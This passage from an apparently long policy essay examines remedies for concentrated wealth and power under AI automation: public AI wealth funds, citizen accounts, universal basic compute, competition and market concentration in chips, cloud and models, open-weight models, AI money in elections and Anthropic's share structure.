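That timing illustrates the main objection to public stakes. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that the government would have a financial stake in its own decision about whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted in The Financial Express, worries that officials would focus on their investment more than on the public interest. Kimball's *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (2026) adds that the state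 would have a reason never to let the companies fail. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, but a later Congress could bail the companies out some other way.

The companies may welcome this entanglement. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman) suggests they want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own weak profits. Salvaggio (2026) reads the April document as corporate positioning in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*. Both are probably right about the motives, but a self-interested offer could still be good for the public if the stake were large and came with no promises about regulation.

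### How large a fund would have to be

The size of the fund equals the yearly dividend times the number of people, divided by the fraction of the fund paid out each year. The United States has about 340 million people.

| Yearly dividend per person | Fund needed at a 5% payout | Fund needed at a 3% payout |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $6.8 trillion | $11 trillion |
| $5,000 | $34 trillion | $57 trillion |
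| $12,000 | $82 trillion | $136 trillion |

American public companies were together worth roughly $70 trillion at the end of 2025, so even a fund that owned all of them could not pay everyone $1,000 a month today.

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that a 50 percent stake in the leading AI companies would be worth $7 trillion, which matches the first row. A 5 percent stake in the same companies would be worth $700 billion and pay about $100 a year per person. Investors value OpenAI at more than $850 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*, so a 5 percent stake in OpenAI alone would pay about $6 a year per person.

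Even the $1,000 is doubtful. Sanders's fund could not sell shares, so it would depend on dividends, and Sanders concedes that many AI companies make no profit. Large American technology companies typically pay out less than 1 percent of their market value a year. At 1 percent, the fund would receive $70 billion a year, or about $200 per person. The commission could vote for higher dividends, but the companies would have to pay them to all shareholders. A 5 percent dividend would cost them $700 billion a year, nearly as much as the big technology companies are likely to invest in 2026.

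A fund of AI shares would protect the public well against growth without people, because the shares would probably soar as wages fell. It would offer little protection in a stall, when the companies would also be losing customers, or if the bubble burst. Sanders's office says the companies would bear any losses, not the government. That is true in that the government would have paid nothing for the shares, but the public's dividend would shrink during a slump. OpenAI's version would be steadier because it also holds shares in other industries.

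### Accounts, worker shares and free computing

Governments could also give the shares to individuals. A 2025 law gives American children born between 2025 and 2028 a "Trump account", an investment account with $1,000 in it. Axios reports that shares from AI companies could go into these accounts, and that Anthropic has argued for "universal pre-distributive capital accounts". At a return of 5 percent after inflation, $1,000 grows to about $2,400 by a child's 18th birthday, so a scheme meant to replace wages would have to provide many times more money.

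Politicians would find it harder to take back private accounts than to cut a dividend, as Alaska did, but the account owners might sell their assets. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many people who needed cash sold theirs cheaply. Drago and Laine cite Russia's sudden transition as a warning, because a few oligarchs ended up with much of the country's wealth. A ban on early sales would prevent this, but people who lost their jobs couldn't use the money.

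Employers are unlikely to share ownership voluntarily to support demand. In the seven-firm example, a firm that gives its workers a dollar of profit gets back only about 7 cents in sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that profit sharing would have to be compulsory to have any effect on automation.

In a 2024 podcast interview, Altman wondered whether people might receive "universal basic compute" instead of a basic income. Everyone would get a slice of the computing capacity that runs a future AI model, and could use, sell or donate it. For someone who sells the slice, this is a basic income with an unpredictable value. If the price of computing halves each year, a fixed amount worth $1,000 today will be worth $125 in three years. A fixed share of all capacity would hold its value better, but it could still be small. If companies sold $500 billion of AI computing a year and gave Americans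 a tenth of it, each person's slice would be worth about $150 a year. Recipients would also get no vote in how the company runs the model.

### Competition lowers prices and speeds up layoffs

More competition helps ordinary people in Wenger's simulation but harms them in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model. The results conflict because each model leaves out an effect of competition. In Wenger's simulation, competition can't eliminate jobs, because the user sets the level of automation. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, it can't lower markups, because each firm produces a fixed quantity and the price adjusts until customers buy it all. Wenger argues in Continuations that where a few firms keep prices high, part of the money transferred to the poor ends up as monopoly profits.

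A rough way to combine the models is to take automation rates from the seven-firm example's formulas and let firms add a markup like Wenger's to their average cost. As in the earlier markup example, a 1 percent rise in price reduces sales by 2 percent. The last two columns show workers' average income divided by the prices they face. In one column, every industry follows this combined model, while in the other, workers spend half their income in such industries and other prices stay at 1.

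| Firms | Tasks automated | Workers' average income | Price | What income buys, all industries | What income buys, half of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.76 | 1.63 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 53% | 0.63 | 1.03 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 7 | 65% | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 69% | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

The first rival brings most of the benefit of competition. Additional competitors help workers only if they lower the price of most of what workers buy, and people who lose their jobs suffer large losses that the averages don't show. The calculation is crude because firms that set prices strategically would probably choose different automation rates. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect over-automation to persist under such competition but don't calculate how large it would be.

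This makes monopoly a bad way to save jobs. Mergers that reduced seven firms to two would lower automation by about 12 points and raise the price by a quarter. An agreement among rivals to automate less would have similar problems, because firms allowed to coordinate layoffs can easily coordinate prices too. Wage insurance or an automation tax could deal with layoffs, while antitrust enforcement dealt with markups.

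Competition among the companies that sell AI has a different effect from competition among those that buy it. If competition among sellers cut the cost of AI from 0.30 to 0.20 per task, the seven firms would automate 75 percent of tasks instead of 65. The joint optimum would also rise by 10 points, so the over-automation gap would stay the same. Workers' average income would fall from 0.545 to 0.475, while AI suppliers would keep less of the gain. Breaking up AI suppliers would therefore help reduce concentrated ownership, but it would also speed up the replacement of workers.

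### Chips, clouds and open-weight models

A single company dominates each stage of the supply of advanced AI chips, while three companies lead in cloud computing and three in language models. The table gives estimates for 2025. The cloud computing estimate comes from Synergy Research, and the language model estimate comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic.

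| Product | Leading companies | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML | All |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | TSMC | 90% |
| AI chips sold for data centres | Nvidia | Over 80% |
| Cloud infrastructure | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 63% |
| Business spending on access to language models | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | 88% |

American antitrust agencies measure concentration by adding up the squares of companies' market shares, and under their 2023 guidelines a market with a total above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The three model companies alone, with shares of 40, 27 and 21 percent, bring the total to 2,770. But the market leader changed within two years, as OpenAI's share fell from 50 percent in 2023 to 27 percent in 2025, by Menlo's estimates. Nobody has displaced Nvidia or TSMC, and a rival to TSMC would need years to build comparable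 factories.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make the market for models more competitive. Suppose a company charges $10 for a job that uses $4 of computing. If an open-weight model can do the job, other hosts can offer it for perhaps $5, and the first company loses most of its $6 margin. The data centre still gets its $4. Cheap models therefore move profits from model companies to users, while the owners of computing capacity earn about as much as before, or more if lower prices increase demand.

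Few people can avoid those owners by running the best models at home. DeepSeek's V3, a large open-weight model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters and needs hundreds of gigabytes of memory. Drago and Laine hope that every home will eventually have suitable chips, but acknowledge that AI is cheap today because data centres pool requests from many users. Still, a person who has downloaded a model keeps it even if its developer changes the terms or a government orders the developer to stop. Open weights protect people better from being cut off than from concentrated wealth, and they also make it impossible to recall a dangerous model.

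### Averting disasters, spreading AI and strengthening democracy

Drago and Laine propose remedies for the loss of leverage under the headings "avert", "diffuse" and "democratize". They begin with averting disasters because they expect governments to put AI under central control after one, such as a pandemic engineered with its help. They want governments to fund defences on the model of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines. These defences would include screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring sewage for new pathogens and using AI to rewrite insecure software.

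To spread AI's benefits, they favour tools that help people work over agents that replace them, and models that small businesses can adapt using their own data. In the long run, they imagine each person having an AI agent that earns money using that person's judgement and local knowledge. They would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards, which addresses Zvi's fear that such systems would end up with nearly everything.

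This part of the plan depends on people staying useful for some time. In April 2025 Drago and Laine used a trend from the evaluator METR, in which the length of tasks AI could complete doubled every seven months. On that trend, AI would need almost seven years to do month-long tasks reliably. METR has since found a doubling time closer to four months, which would cut that estimate to four years. If everyone can run much the same personal agent, competition will also push its earnings down towards the cost of its computing, unless its owner knows something others don't.

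The democratic reforms include campaign finance rules, stronger anti-corruption laws, and courts and legislatures fast enough to check a government equipped with AI before it acts. AI could also track which companies lobbied for a bill and what they changed. Drago and Laine also want a sovereign wealth fund, even though they distrust state control of AI and cite Stalin's use of powers that were supposed to be temporary. These positions are compatible only if the fund collects money without running the companies, as Norway's does. Sanders's commission is close to the kind of state control they fear.

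### AI companies' money in elections

AI companies and their investors can already spend heavily against candidates who want to regulate them. Leading the Future, a political group whose funders include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025 for the 2026 elections. Meta committed about $65 million, mainly to state races. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

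These sums are small beside the roughly $16 billion that all sides spent on the 2024 federal elections, but they go much further in a primary with few voters. They also cost the donors far less than a tax like the one in Casar's bill could cost AI companies. Roll Call reports that Sanders complained that the threat of such spending hangs over any negotiation with AI executives.

The split between Anthropic and its rivals gives politicians on both sides some support, as expected from the argument about rivalry among owners. But it also leaves voters partly choosing between candidates with different AI donors. Limits on the money would help, but the Supreme Court has treated campaign spending as protected speech since 1976 and extended that protection to companies in 2010. In 2024, Maine's voters approved a $5,000 cap on donations to independent political groups, but a federal judge blocked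 it the next year. Public matching funds, such as New York City's, face fewer legal obstacles because they give extra money to candidates with small donors without restricting anyone else.

### Who controls the companies

Owning shares in a company doesn't always bring power over it. In October 2026 Fortune described the dual-class share structure in Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public. A trust whose members may not directly own the company's stock elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders' holding company has 50.1 percent of the vote through a single share. The founders lose this control if fewer than three of them are in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, though it can be amended.

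The arrangement could let Anthropic turn down a profitable but dangerous product that ordinary shareholders would insist on. It also leaves important decisions to a handful of people whom the public didn't choose and can't remove. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which could greatly reduce the concentration of wealth. But they can do so without losing the vote, so power could remain as concentrated as before.

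The same problem affects public wealth funds. A fund that held even half of Anthropic's ordinary shares would receive half of the dividends on them, but the founders would still outvote it on any issue they cared about. To give citizens control, the law has to give the fund votes as well as shares.

### Conditions for a middle path

Critics fear that these measures would slow useful growth. If they reduced growth from 3 percent a year to 2.5, output would be 9 percent lower after 20 years, leaving less for medicine and for transfers to displaced workers. A large one-time stock tax is particularly risky because investors may not believe it will happen only once. If the tax also applied to companies that reached the threshold later, the owners of a start-up worth $5 billion could lose $2.5 billion by letting its sales pass $200 million. The growth objection is much weaker against rules on campaign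 money or a small, diversified fund.

Other critics fear the state more than the companies. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* describes a commission whose influence would reach far beyond AI. Small ownership stakes and independent managers reduce that danger, but they remove the power to block layoffs, which is much of what Sanders wants.

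The table matches each proposal to the four claims in the dead economy theory: AI replaces workers, spending falls, ownership concentrates and most people lose political power.

| Proposal | What it needs | Claim it answers | Who opposes it and why | Has a government adopted it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation tax | A way to count automated tasks, at home and abroad | Replacement, spending | AI companies and many economists, because it discourages useful automation | No, though South Korea reduced tax breaks for automation equipment in 2018 |
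| Basic income or negative income tax | Revenue that doesn't depend on wages | Spending | Taxpayers who would pay more, and people who want aid tied to work | No rich country has a full national scheme |
| Public wealth fund | A source of shares, a payout rule and limits on political control | Ownership, and spending if the fund is large | Free-market groups, because the state would protect its investments | Alaska and Norway, with oil money |
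| Citizen accounts | Large deposits, time to grow and limits on early sales | Ownership | People worried about the cost, or about richer families adding more | The United States, for children and on a small scale |
| Universal basic compute | Spare capacity and a market for reselling it | Spending, ownership | People who would rather give cash | No |
| Competition among AI suppliers | Enforcement in chips and cloud computing as well as models | Ownership, power | Large technology companies, and officials who want national champions | General antitrust laws in many countries |
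| Open-weight models | Affordable computing and defences against misuse | Power, and partly ownership | Security officials, because nobody can recall a released model | Switzerland funded one, Apertus, in 2025 |
| AI that assists workers | Tasks that people still do better | Replacement | Firms that save more by replacing staff | No government requires it |
| Limits on political money | In the United States, a change in constitutional law | Power | Donors and some free-speech groups | Canada, France and the United Kingdom cap campaign spending |
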